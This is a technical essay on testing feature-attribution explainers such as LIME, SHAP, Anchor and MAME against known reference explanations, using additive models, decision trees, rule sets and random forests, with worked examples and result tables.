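Averages also hide a lot of variation between cases. On the Adult dataset, LIME's explanations ranged from the lowest possible correlation to the highest.

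### Slopes as the reference

In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) avoids relying on fidelity by generating artificial classifiers designed so that the reasons for their decisions are known. This approach also covers models more complicated than linear ones.

Rahnama and colleagues describe a version for feature scores in which the classifier comes from a formula that may contain terms such as sines and cosines. For each input, the procedure finds the nearest point on the boundary between the classes. The reference explanation is the formula's derivative, or slope, with respect to each feature at that point. The Python library teex implements Guidotti's linear classifier.

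The slopes of a linear formula are its coefficients, so every input gets the same reference. Rahnama and colleagues show this with 1,000 points generated from $2x_0-x_1$ and object that a local reference ought to depend on the input. They raise the same objection to OpenXAI, a benchmark that uses the weights of a logistic regression as the reference for every case. Whether the objection is fair depends on what the explanation is meant to show. A linear model responds to a small change in the same way everywhere, so a constant reference is correct for a method that estimates slopes but wrong for SHAP.

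*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* raises the stronger objection that a slope can be negative where the contribution is positive. In an additive model whose predicted accident risk falls with age until 50, the slope at age 25 is negative, but the contribution is positive if 25-year-olds have a higher predicted risk than the average driver. An insurer needs the contribution to justify this year's premium, while a driver wondering about next year's needs the slope.

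A gradient can be a fair reference for LIME when LIME's neighbourhood is small, but the tester should take it at the input itself. Guidotti instead takes it at the nearest boundary point, so the reference describes the model's behaviour there. If the boundary lies at age 35, the reference for the 25-year-old is the slope at 35, where the curve may be much flatter.

### Interactions and the choice of how to split them

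So far, each feature has had its own term. When features interact, the model does not determine how to divide their joint effect among them. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that a model has no unique additive explanation if it has non-additive components, or if it is purely additive but its components are correlated.

The loan model that approves only applicants with both a steady job and a clean record shows why. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the applicant has the job and the record, and 0 otherwise, with half of all applicants having each. The model is $ab$, but it is equally

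$$ab=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\big(a-\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12\big(b-\tfrac12\big)+\big(a-\tfrac12\big)\big(b-\tfrac12\big).$$

For an applicant with both, the left side assigns the whole output of 1 to the combination. The right side assigns 1/4 each to the baseline, the job, the record and the combination. SHAP splits the combination's 1/4 equally between the two features, so each gets 3/8. A reference with separate amounts for $a$ and $b$ would favour methods that happen to split the interaction in the same way.

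Carmichael and Scheirer deal with this by leaving interactions whole. They write the model as a sum of effects,

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j})=\sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j,$$

where $D_j$ is the set of features that effect $j$ uses and $C_j$ is the amount it adds to the output. An effect of one feature is a main effect, and an effect of several is an interaction. The functions $f_j$ can have any shape and may even be small neural networks. The reference explanation is the list of feature sets with their contributions.

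This creates a new difficulty, because LIME and SHAP give one score per feature and may have no score for a pair. The MatchEffects algorithm works out which scores a tester can fairly compare:

1. It lists the model's effects on one side and the explainer's on the other.
2. It links two effects from opposite sides if they share a feature.
3. It puts all effects that are linked, directly or through others, into one group.
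4. It adds up the contributions on each side of a group and compares the totals. If both sides of every group contain exactly the same effects, it compares them one by one.

Suppose the model has the effects {a}, {b}, {b, c} and {d}, and the explainer scores a, b, c and d separately. The scores for a and d match the effects {a} and {d} one to one. The scores for b and c go into one group with the effects {b} and {b, c}, so only the sum of those two scores is compared with the group's effects.

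The drawback is that the test accepts any split within a group. If the true total for b and c is 2, scores of 1 and 1 pass, and so do 50 and −48. In the extreme case, a model has a single effect that involves every feature, so all the scores fall into one group and the test checks only whether they add up to the output, which is a fidelity check. SHAP passes because its scores add up by construction.

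Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second number, MaIoU (mean-average intersection over union), which shows how informative the matching was. For each link, it divides the number of features the two effects share by the number of features in either. It averages these fractions within each group and then across groups:

$$\text{MaIoU}=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac1{|E_g|}\sum_{(D,\hat D)\in E_g}\frac{|D\cap\hat D|}{|D\cup\hat D|}.$$

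Here $G$ is the number of groups, $E_g$ is the set of links in group $g$, and $D$ and $\hat D$ are the linked effects of the model and the explainer. In the example, the groups for a and d score 1. The links in the third group score 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which average 2/3, so the MaIoU is 8/9. If a model had one effect covering ten features and the explainer gave ten separate scores, the MaIoU would be only 0.1, too low for a low error to mean much.

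### How five explainers did on additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer tested LIME, SHAP, SHAPR, partial dependence plots (PDPs) and MAPLE. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features by estimating the hidden features from the revealed ones. A PDP shows the model's average output when one feature has a given value, and Carmichael and Scheirer used the plot's height at the input's value as the feature's score. MAPLE uses a forest of decision trees to find training cases that resemble the input, then fits a linear model to them.

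The first test used 2,000 randomly generated formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. Some had interactions of two or three features, and some left up to 95% of the features unused. Every explainer disagreed more with the reference as the number of features, the number of interactions and the order of the interactions increased. SHAP stayed closest to the reference.

However, the explainers did not all cover the same formulas. SHAP explained 91% of them, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. MAPLE and SHAPR ran out of time or memory on some formulas. LIME's altered copies often fell where a formula has no value, for example because it would take the logarithm of a negative number. LIME appeared to improve with more features, but only because the large models it could explain were simple.

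The second test used models trained on real data. Some were generalised additive models (GAMs), which fit a smooth curve to each effect, and others were neural networks with the same additive structure. The error below is the cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the true ones. It is 0 when they are in the same proportions, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exactly opposed. The figures match those in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*.

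| Data | Model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO (credit) | GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
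| FICO (credit) | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| MNIST (digits) | Neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

Much of SHAP's enormous lead follows from the design of the test. The effects in one group share no features with those in another, so the exact Shapley values within a group add up to the group's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back, so exact SHAP values would have no error, however complicated the interactions inside the group. Any error that SHAP did show must come from the estimation or the set-up, such as the software's use of 100 points to summarise the background data. The test is a good check on SHAP's software, but it provides little evidence about whether a Shapley value is a helpful description of an interaction.

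LIME has the opposite problem, because multiplying a slope by a feature's value gives the contribution only if the effect is a straight line through zero. For the effect $x^2$ at $x=3$, the contribution is 9, but the slope is 6, so even a perfect slope estimate would give 18, twice the correct value. This may be why LIME did so much worse on the GAMs, if their curves bent more sharply than the networks' did. PDP is also at a disadvantage, because the average output at one feature's value includes the average of all the other effects. The paper describes a correction for SHAP's baseline but not for PDP's.

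Carmichael and Scheirer find it surprising that SHAPR did worse than plain SHAP. This is less surprising on the real data, because SHAPR estimates a different quantity. If $c$ in the first example were correlated with $b$, SHAPR could give $c$ a nonzero score even though its coefficient is zero. But the features in the generated formulas were independent, so this difference can't explain SHAPR's worse results there.

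The MaIoU on the Boston data was 0.98 for most explainers, so nearly all their scores had a direct counterpart. MAPLE's was 0.21 because it selects few features. On the digits, the MaIoU was 0.5 for every explainer. Each effect in that network covers two pixels, so the comparison checked only the sums over pairs of pixels.

The errors still matter despite these reservations, because many people read LIME's scores as contributions. One feature in the Boston data is derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town, and the neural network used it to predict house prices. Relative to the usual spread of contributions, the error for this feature was 0.13 for SHAP, 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. MAPLE failed to detect the feature's effect, so someone using it to check the model for racial bias would have missed it.

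### Features that a model uses although they are unrelated to the target

A linear model can give a large weight to a feature that has no relation to what it predicts. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their coats and wants their body weight. The scale shows body weight plus coat, and the clinic also knows what each coat weighs. The best model is

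$$\text{body weight}=\text{scale reading}-\text{coat}.$$

In this clinic, heavy and light people wear the same coats, so the coat alone gives no information about a patient's weight. It still gets a coefficient of −1 because subtracting it removes an error from the other feature.

Training finds this solution by itself. Linear regression sets the weights to $w=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y)$, where $\mathrm{cov}(x,y)$ records how each feature varies with the target and $\Sigma$ records how the features vary with each other. If the variance is $s^2$ for body weight and $n^2$ for coats, then

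$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}s^2+n^2 & n^2\\ n^2 & n^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{cov}(x,y)=\begin{pmatrix}s^2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the middle means that coats are unrelated to body weight. The coat still has a nonzero coefficient because it is correlated with the scale reading.

For the white-box check, the reference explanation should include the coat. If a patient's reading is 83 kg with a 3 kg coat, and the averages are 72 kg and 2 kg, the contributions relative to the mean are +11 kg for the reading and −1 kg for the coat. Together they explain why the model's output is 10 kg above average. An explanation that left out the coat would be wrong about the model, because entering a different coat weight would change its output.

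The argument against naming the coat is that readers might misinterpret its score. Many people use feature scores to learn about the world, and they might take the −1 to mean that people with heavy coats weigh less. In medicine, the same mistake could lead researchers to pursue a measurement that has nothing to do with the disease. That risk is serious, but the explanation isn't at fault, since it describes the model correctly. Leaving out the coat would make the explanation safer for someone studying patients, but useless for checking what the model does when the coat's weight is missing or wrong.

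Testers need to settle whether the coat should get a score before they compare results from different studies. Giving it one is an error in a synthetic test that counts only features related to the target as important, but a white-box check requires it. SHAPR doesn't resolve the conflict. Revealing the coat before the reading leaves SHAPR's estimate of the output unchanged, because a heavier coat also means a higher expected reading. Revealing the coat after the reading does change the estimate, and SHAPR averages over both orders, so the coat still gets a score.

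The baseline that ranks features by their correlation with the target can't find suppressor variables, so including a few in the training data helps to separate methods that describe the model from methods that describe the data.

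## Decision trees and rules: the path taken and the reasons that suffice

For a decision tree, the obvious reference explanation is the path, which is the sequence of tests applied to the input on its way to a leaf. But the path can include features that the output doesn't depend on.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has collateral or a clean record. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the applicant has collateral, $x_2$ be 1 if the record is clean, and the output be 1 for approval. A tree for this policy tests $x_1$ first and approves if it is 1. Otherwise it tests $x_2$, approves if that is 1 and refuses if it is 0. An applicant with a clean record but no collateral is the input (0, 1), and the path tests both features. But the clean record is enough for approval, since the tree would also approve the same applicant with collateral. Collateral is on the path only because the tree tests it first.

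An explanation that names only the clean record has a recall of 50% when scored against the two features on the path, and 100% when scored against the one feature the approval depends on.

That second reference is a sufficient reason, a smallest set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, a set of features $S$ is sufficient if

$$f(z)=f(x)\ \text{ for every input } z \text{ with } z_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S.$$

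A sufficient set of features is a sufficient reason if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Sufficient reasons are "smallest" only in this sense, so one input can have several, and they can differ in size. The table compares the references for all four kinds of applicant. The Shapley values assume that the two features are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Input ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Output | Features on the path | Sufficient reasons | Single changes that alter the output | Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
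|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | $x_1$, $x_2$ | {$x_2$} | $x_2$ | −1/8, 3/8 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | $x_1$ | {$x_1$} | $x_1$ | 3/8, −1/8 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | $x_1$ | {$x_1$}, {$x_2$} | none | 1/8, 1/8 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | $x_1$, $x_2$ | {$x_1$, $x_2$} | either one | −3/8, −3/8 |

In the 2016 test of LIME, the greedy procedure failed on cases like the third row, because deleting either feature alone leaves the output unchanged. Shapley values assign credit to both features because the calculation also includes the case where both are unknown.

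Another drawback of using the path as a reference is that it depends on the order of the tests. A tree that tests the clean record first would approve the same applicants, but its path for (0, 1) would contain only $x_2$. The recall of the explanation "clean record" would rise from 50% to 100%, although neither the explanation nor any of the model's outputs had changed. A method that uses only inputs and outputs could not distinguish the two trees, and their sufficient reasons are the same. The path is still the right reference for questions about the procedure, such as which of an applicant's details the lender looked up.

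LIME's explanation can match either reference, depending on its settings. If LIME weights all four kinds of applicant equally, the best linear fit to this model has a slope of 1/2 for each feature, so the explanation of (0, 1) includes both features, as the path does. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, the input (1, 0) gets almost no weight because it differs from (0, 1) in both features. The slopes then approach 0 for collateral and 1 for the clean record, which matches the sufficient reason.

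### How often paths contain redundant tests

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if it tests features that aren't needed to guarantee its prediction. They prove that for some functions, every decision tree has a redundant path. One example is a model that outputs 1 whenever at least one of $m$ features is 1. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a value of 1 fixes the output at 1, and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. Some input therefore gets its first 1 at the last of $m$ tests, although that last feature alone guarantees the prediction. With ten features, an explanation that named only the last one would have a recall of 10% against this path.

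Redundancy is also common in trees trained on real data. Izza and colleagues trained trees with two programs, Interpretable AI (limited to a depth of six) and ITI. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees were redundant. In the Interpretable AI trees, no paths were redundant on a dataset of handwritten digits, but 86% were redundant on a dataset about cars, and on average 45% of the features on those paths were unnecessary. All 24 example trees that Izza and colleagues list from textbooks and papers had at least one redundant path.

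Training methods that look for the smallest accurate tree don't solve the problem. In one such tree, for tic-tac-toe, six of the eight paths contain redundant tests. One path tests whether player X holds each of five squares, though two are enough to fix the prediction. Another such tree predicts whether someone will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the path tests all three features, but age and prior offences settle the prediction. Anyone reading the path would think that the juvenile record had mattered.

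The largest differences come from deep trees. One ITI path for thyroid data has 40 tests, while its sufficient reasons contain five or six features. Izza and colleagues say that ITI's trees test the same feature repeatedly, so the gap probably overstates how many features are unnecessary.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. In the white-box check, an explanation may therefore have low recall against the path because the path includes features that the prediction doesn't need. A tester should report the share of held-out inputs whose paths are redundant in this way. It can differ a lot from the share of the tree's paths that are redundant, because some leaves receive far more inputs than others.

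### Finding the sufficient reasons

A program can quickly find a sufficient reason for a tree's prediction. It starts with the features on the path and tries removing each in turn. If removing a feature would allow an input to reach a leaf with a different prediction, the program puts that feature back.

Izza and colleagues use a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an online post. The person skips all long posts, reads short posts that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short follow-up by a known author, the path tests length, thread and author. The length test is necessary because without it the explanation would also cover long posts, which the person skips. The thread test is redundant because the person also reads short posts that start a new thread. The author test is necessary because the person skips follow-ups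 by unknown authors. Knowing that the post is short and the author is known is therefore sufficient to predict that the person will read it. For the Interpretable AI trees, removing the redundant features from a whole tree took 0.06 seconds on average.

A sufficient reason can also consist of features that the tree doesn't test on the path. For a long follow-up by an unknown author, the tree tests only the length and predicts a skip. But it predicts a skip for every follow-up by an unknown author, long or short, so thread and author together are a second sufficient reason. An explanation that named those two features would have a recall of zero against the path, even though their values guarantee the prediction. Izza and colleagues leave out such reasons because they aim to explain the path. I see no grounds for excluding them when testing a method that sees only outputs, so the tester should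 accept a match with either reason.

The search above would miss the second reason because it starts with only the features on the path. A tester who wants all the reasons has to start with all the features, and the order in which the tester removes them then determines which reason the search finds. Listing every reason can take much longer because the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

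A sufficient reason must guarantee the prediction for every combination of the other features' values, including impossible ones. If a credit tree's prediction changed only for 20-year-olds with 30 years of employment, age could be part of the sufficient reason for many ordinary applicants. A method that samples realistic inputs would never sample this exception, and it would be scored as wrong against the reference for leaving out age.

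### The logical case against Shapley values

A series of papers criticising SHAP also uses sufficient reasons. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one a value of zero. They used exact values, so errors in SHAP's estimates can't be the cause. The first mismatch also occurs in the lender's tree, where collateral is irrelevant for the applicant (0, 1) but has a Shapley value of −1/8.

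*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the highest Shapley value. The tree has four yes-or-no features and behaves like an alarm that sounds only if it is armed and exactly one of its three sensors is triggered. The input is an armed alarm with no sensor triggered. The untriggered sensors are enough to keep the alarm silent whether or not it is armed, so the arming feature is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each sensor.

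To see how common such cases are, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. The last column below shows their counts divided by the total number of inputs (16 per function).

| Disagreement | Functions with at least one such input | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
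| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

Scores are compared by size, ignoring signs. The percentages of functions are high partly because each function has 16 chances to produce a disagreement. Wrong rankings affect about one input in ten, which is still a lot. It is hard to say what this means for trained models, which are not a random selection from all possible functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of yes-or-no features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that the examples are too simple by arguing that the vast number of counterexamples is evidence enough. The counterexamples do show that Shapley values don't guarantee a correct ranking by relevance, but not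 how often Shapley values fail on real models.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tree with two features that outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1. When $x_1$ is 0, it outputs 3/2 if $x_2$ is 1 and −1/2 if $x_2$ is 0. For the input (1, 1), the path and the only sufficient reason both consist of $x_1$ alone, but SHAP's exact scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$.

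The SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero because it averages two changes that cancel out. The average output is 3/4. Revealing $x_1$ first raises it to 1, a change of +1/4. Revealing $x_2$ first raises it to 5/4, and revealing $x_1$ then lowers it to 1, a change of −1/4. If a white-box check compared only the top feature, a perfectly computed SHAP explanation would fail on this input against either reference. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous functions with the same problem, so it does not require the sudden jumps in a tree's output.

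### What a Shapley value measures instead

The best defence of Shapley values is that they measure how far each feature's value moves the average output, whereas a sufficient reason identifies the values that guarantee the output. For the applicant without collateral, −1/8 is reasonable by that measure, because lacking collateral closes one of the two routes to approval. In the alarm example, arming the alarm makes it more likely to sound and the quiet sensors make it less likely, as the signs indicate. The arming also matters to someone who wants to know how close the alarm came to sounding, because a single triggered sensor would set it off while it is armed.

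Marques-Silva and Huang rejected the argument from signs. In 55.03% of the functions they examined, there is an input for which an irrelevant feature and a relevant one have scores with the same sign, so the sign can't be used to pick out the irrelevant features. This doesn't affect the broader defence that the scores were never meant to measure relevance.

The drawback of that defence is that people do read the scores as measures of relevance. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Strumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is guaranteed only for a feature that doesn't affect the model's output on any input. A reader would naturally take the statement to be about the prediction at hand, and might also assume that a score of 0 means no influence. The two-feature tree shows that both readings are wrong. Ranking features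 by the size of their scores makes misunderstanding more likely because it hides the signs.

Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading unless the features scored zero are exactly the irrelevant ones. Shapley values are misleading by that definition, but whether they would mislead a particular person depends on what that person wants to know, which the definition doesn't cover.

Relevance is a poor reference for some models. In a linear regression, changing any feature with a nonzero weight changes the output, so every such feature is relevant, however small its weight. Létoffé and colleagues allow for this by treating outputs within a distance $\delta$ of each other as the same. The tester has to choose $\delta$, and the choice can affect which features count as relevant.

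The critics have also proposed a replacement. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the problem lies in what SHAP feeds into the Shapley formula, not in the formula itself. Instead of the average output, the proposed version uses

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ are sufficient}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the applicant (0, 1), this gives 0 to collateral and 1 to the clean record. For an applicant with both, it gives 1/2 to each. In the two-feature tree, it gives $x_1$ the full score of 1.

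*Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple kinds of classifier, so no measure that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features can be computed quickly in general. Decision trees are an exception, because a program can quickly list the smallest sets of features whose values would have to change to alter the prediction. The relevant features are those that appear in at least one of these sets.

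Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those of nuSHAP, their software for estimating the new scores. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The two methods often ranked features similarly for decision trees, with an average overlap of 0.84 on one dataset and about 0.7 on another. The average overlap was between 0.31 and 0.53 for logistic regression, and 0.00 for a neural network that recognises digits.

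That last figure may be due more to nuSHAP than to SHAP. In these experiments, nuSHAP counted a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input with the same values for those features had a different output. Few sampled images will share the exact values of several pixels, so even a small, arbitrary set of pixels can pass.

The fair reference for a white-box check of SHAP on a tree is the tree's exact Shapley values, because those are what SHAP is supposed to estimate. If users will assume that the top-ranked features decided the outcome, the tester should also report how often those features are relevant, since SHAP could estimate the Shapley values very accurately and still often rank irrelevant features at the top.

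### Rules that apply and rules that don't

A rule-based model also has an obvious reference, the rules whose conditions the input meets. Unlike a tree's path, which can include unnecessary features, this list can omit features that the decision depends on. Suppose the lender writes its policy as two rules, "approve if there is collateral" and "approve if the record is clean", and refuses everyone else. A refused applicant meets neither rule, so the list is empty. But the refusal depends on both features, so the sufficient reason for it includes both.

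This affects the test of Anchor in *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, which used 100,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. Anchor looks for a rule such that the model makes the same prediction for nearly all inputs that meet it. For one loan that the model predicted would go bad, Anchor's rule included the condition that the loan amount was at least 9.5, in the model's rescaled units. None of the model's own rules that the loan met contained this condition, so the paper calls the explanation wrong. It warns that an applicant might ask for a smaller loan next time and gain nothing.

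However, the paper's examples of the model's rules suggest that Anchor may have been right. One rule applies to individual applicants whose last payment was at least 8.0 and whose loan amount is below 9.2. According to the paper's reading of the weights, meeting this rule counts in the applicant's favour. A loan of 9.5 or more can't meet it. If this applicant met the other two conditions, a smaller loan would have satisfied the rule, so the size of the loan did contribute to the bad prediction. The paper doesn't give the applicant's other details, so we can't tell whether Anchor was right. The paper could have settled this by running the model again with a smaller loan and everything else unchanged.

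The path would be an equally poor reference for Anchor. For the lender's applicant (0, 1), the rule "clean record" gives the right prediction for everyone who meets it, while "no collateral" does so for only half. Anchor should therefore return "clean record" alone, which is the sufficient reason but only half of the path. Marques-Silva and Huang point out that Anchor's rules, unlike sufficient reasons, may not always hold. On a small tree, a tester can calculate exactly how often each rule holds and compare that with the precision Anchor reports.

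Some methods explain a whole model with a set of rules, and a tester may want to compare these with the model's rules one by one. Here too, redundant tests can make a correct explanation look wrong. Read as rules, the two approving paths of the lender's tree are "collateral" and "no collateral and a clean record". An explanation with the rules "collateral" and "clean record" makes the same decision for every applicant, but only one of its two rules matches exactly. If the tester first reduces each path to a sufficient reason, the second path becomes "clean record" and both rules match. This doesn't always work, because two different rule sets can agree on every input even when neither has redundant conditions. If the match is low, the tester should check whether the two sets ever make different predictions before calling the explanation wrong.

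## Random forests: comparing an explanation with a partly readable model

The path a case takes through a decision tree is an exact record of how the tree made its prediction, even if some of the tests on the path made no difference. A random forest produces one such path per tree and then combines the results. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes a model that the Dutch insurer Achmea built to find fraud in sick-leave insurance. It combined 100 forests of 500 trees each and contained 1.3 million decisions. With an average of about 26 decisions per tree, a reader could follow any one of the 50,000 trees, but not all of them for one policy.

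Random forests are conventionally treated as black boxes. Ribeiro and colleagues used one as their example of a model that nobody can interpret without help. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) distinguishes three levels of transparency: whether a person can simulate the model, explain its parts, and understand the procedure that produces its output. It classes collections of trees as meeting none of the three. That seems too strict about the parts, because a test in a forest is as readable as a test in a single tree. Nauta and colleagues list comparison with a forest under the white-box check, but as a variant in which the model is not fully transparent.

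The hard part for a tester is combining the paths from different trees. A lender's forest might have three trees, one testing for collateral, one for a clean record and one for a steady job, and approve anyone who gets at least two votes. If an applicant lacks only the steady job, the three paths together contain all three features, although collateral and the clean record already guarantee approval. In a forest of hundreds of deep trees, the paths for one input will usually contain nearly every feature. If a tester used all the features on those paths as the reference, almost any feature an explainer named would count as correct.

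### The comparison with forest importances

Forest software also outputs an importance score for each feature, and a tester can use those scores as the reference. Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, did this to test MAME, a method that builds a hierarchy of explanations. At the bottom of the hierarchy, every training case has its own LIME explanation. Higher up, groups of cases share one, and at the top a single explanation covers the whole dataset. If $\theta_i$ is the list of weights that explains case $i$, MAME makes the following sum as small as possible:

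$$\sum_i\sum_{z\in N_i}\psi(x_i,z)\big(f(z)-\theta_i^{\top}z\big)^2+\sum_i\alpha_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_1+\beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert_2$$

The first term is LIME's weighted error on altered copies $z$ of each case. The second keeps each explanation short, and the third penalises differences between the explanations of linked cases. With $\beta=0$ every case is separate, and more cases merge as $\beta$ increases. The main comparison method, Two Step, computes the LIME explanations first and then groups them without checking the result against the forest's outputs.

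These methods explain single cases or groups, while the forest's importances describe the whole model. To compare them, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues added up the sizes of the weights. For LIME, the global score of feature $j$ is

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\theta_{ij}|},$$

and for MAME and Two Step the sum also runs over every level of the hierarchy. They then ranked the features by this score and by the forest's importances, and computed Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings. The forests had between 100 and 500 trees, and each result comes from one random split of the data, with 75% for training.

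In the NeurIPS conference version, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues switched to Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. They also averaged over five splits for every dataset except ATIS, which has a standard split. The table gives both sets of results.

| Dataset | Cases, features | Kendall: LIME | Two Step | MAME | Pearson: LIME | Two Step | MAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
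| Auto MPG (fuel use of cars) | 392, 7 | 0.4800 | 0.4667 | 0.5267 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Retention (synthetic staff records) | 1,200, 8 | 0.5158 | 0.5368 | 0.5474 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| HELOC (home credit) | 1,000, 22 | 0.6623 | 0.6537 | 0.6883 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Waveform (noisy mixtures of waves) | 5,000, 21 | 0.1905 | 0.5333 | 0.2952 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| ATIS (air travel queries) | 5,871, 128 | 0.6976 | 0.7089 | 0.7547 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

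Kendall's coefficient is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. HELOC's 22 features form 231 pairs. Assuming no ties, MAME ordered 195 of them as the forest did, LIME 192 and Two Step 191. MAME's lead over LIME is three pairs on a single split, which is too little to show that MAME is better.

On Waveform, Two Step clearly did best, agreeing on 161 of 210 pairs, against 136 for MAME and 125 for LIME. LIME's result is hardly evidence of any agreement, because a random ranking would reach its coefficient of 0.19 about one time in nine. For a random ranking of $n$ features, the coefficient has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(2n+5)/(9n(n-1))}$, which is 0.16 for 21 features.

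The Auto MPG figures can't come from ranking seven features, since no whole number of matching pairs out of 21 gives 0.48. All three figures fit a ranking of 25 columns, and the Retention figures fit a ranking of 20 columns instead of eight features. The study evidently turned each categorical feature, such as a car's country of origin, into several yes-or-no columns and ranked those columns separately.

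In the published version, MAME no longer leads on Retention and only ties with Two Step on Auto MPG. It leads by 0.01 on both HELOC and ATIS. LIME's figure for Waveform rises from 0.19 to 0.60. The new splits may explain part of the rise, but the change of measure matters too. A few features with very large scores can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the order of the rest is nearly random, whereas Kendall's coefficient gives every pair of features the same weight.

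### What the set-up could and could not detect

For speed, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues gave LIME only ten altered copies of each case to learn from, compared with the 15,000 that Ribeiro and colleagues used. Ten copies are very few for estimating the effects of 22 features, let alone 128, so the test probably understates how well LIME can perform. The small number affects MAME less because MAME pools information across cases.

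The explanations also covered fewer classes than the reference. On Waveform, the methods explained the forest's probability for one of three classes. On ATIS, they explained its probability for one of 26 query purposes, a request about flights. The reference, the forest's feature importances, covers all the classes together. A feature that only separates the other two Waveform classes could therefore rank high in the reference and correctly score low in the explanation.

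The most serious limitation is that this comparison can't show whether a local explanation is correct for the case it explains, because it adds up the weights across cases. If someone shuffled LIME's explanations so that every loan applicant received another applicant's, the sums $I_j$ would stay the same, and so would the correlation with the forest. The sums also ignore the signs of the weights, so an explainer that got every direction wrong would score as well as one that got them all right.

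Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also ran a user study on HELOC, with a forest of 100 trees. They showed 30 data scientists explanations of four groups of applicants and asked them to guess the repayment probability that the forest would give to ten other applicants. The mean squared error of the guesses was 0.033 with MAME and 0.109 with Two Step, yet the two methods' correlations with the forest's importances were almost equal on the same dataset. The importance comparison therefore didn't reflect how much more useful MAME's explanations were for predicting the forest's outputs.

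### Three importance scores for the same forest

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues don't say which of a forest's importance scores they used. The most likely candidate is impurity importance, the usual built-in score. Impurity measures how mixed the labels in a group of training cases are. With two classes, the common Gini version is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of one class. It is zero for a group with a single label and largest for an even mix. If $n$ training cases reach a split, and $n_L$ of them go left and $n_R$ go right, the split reduces impurity by

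$$i-\frac{n_L\,i_L+n_R\,i_R}{n},$$

where $i$ is the impurity before the split and $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the impurities of the two parts. To get a feature's impurity importance, the software multiplies each reduction by the share of all training cases that reach the split, adds up the results over every split on that feature, and averages over the trees.

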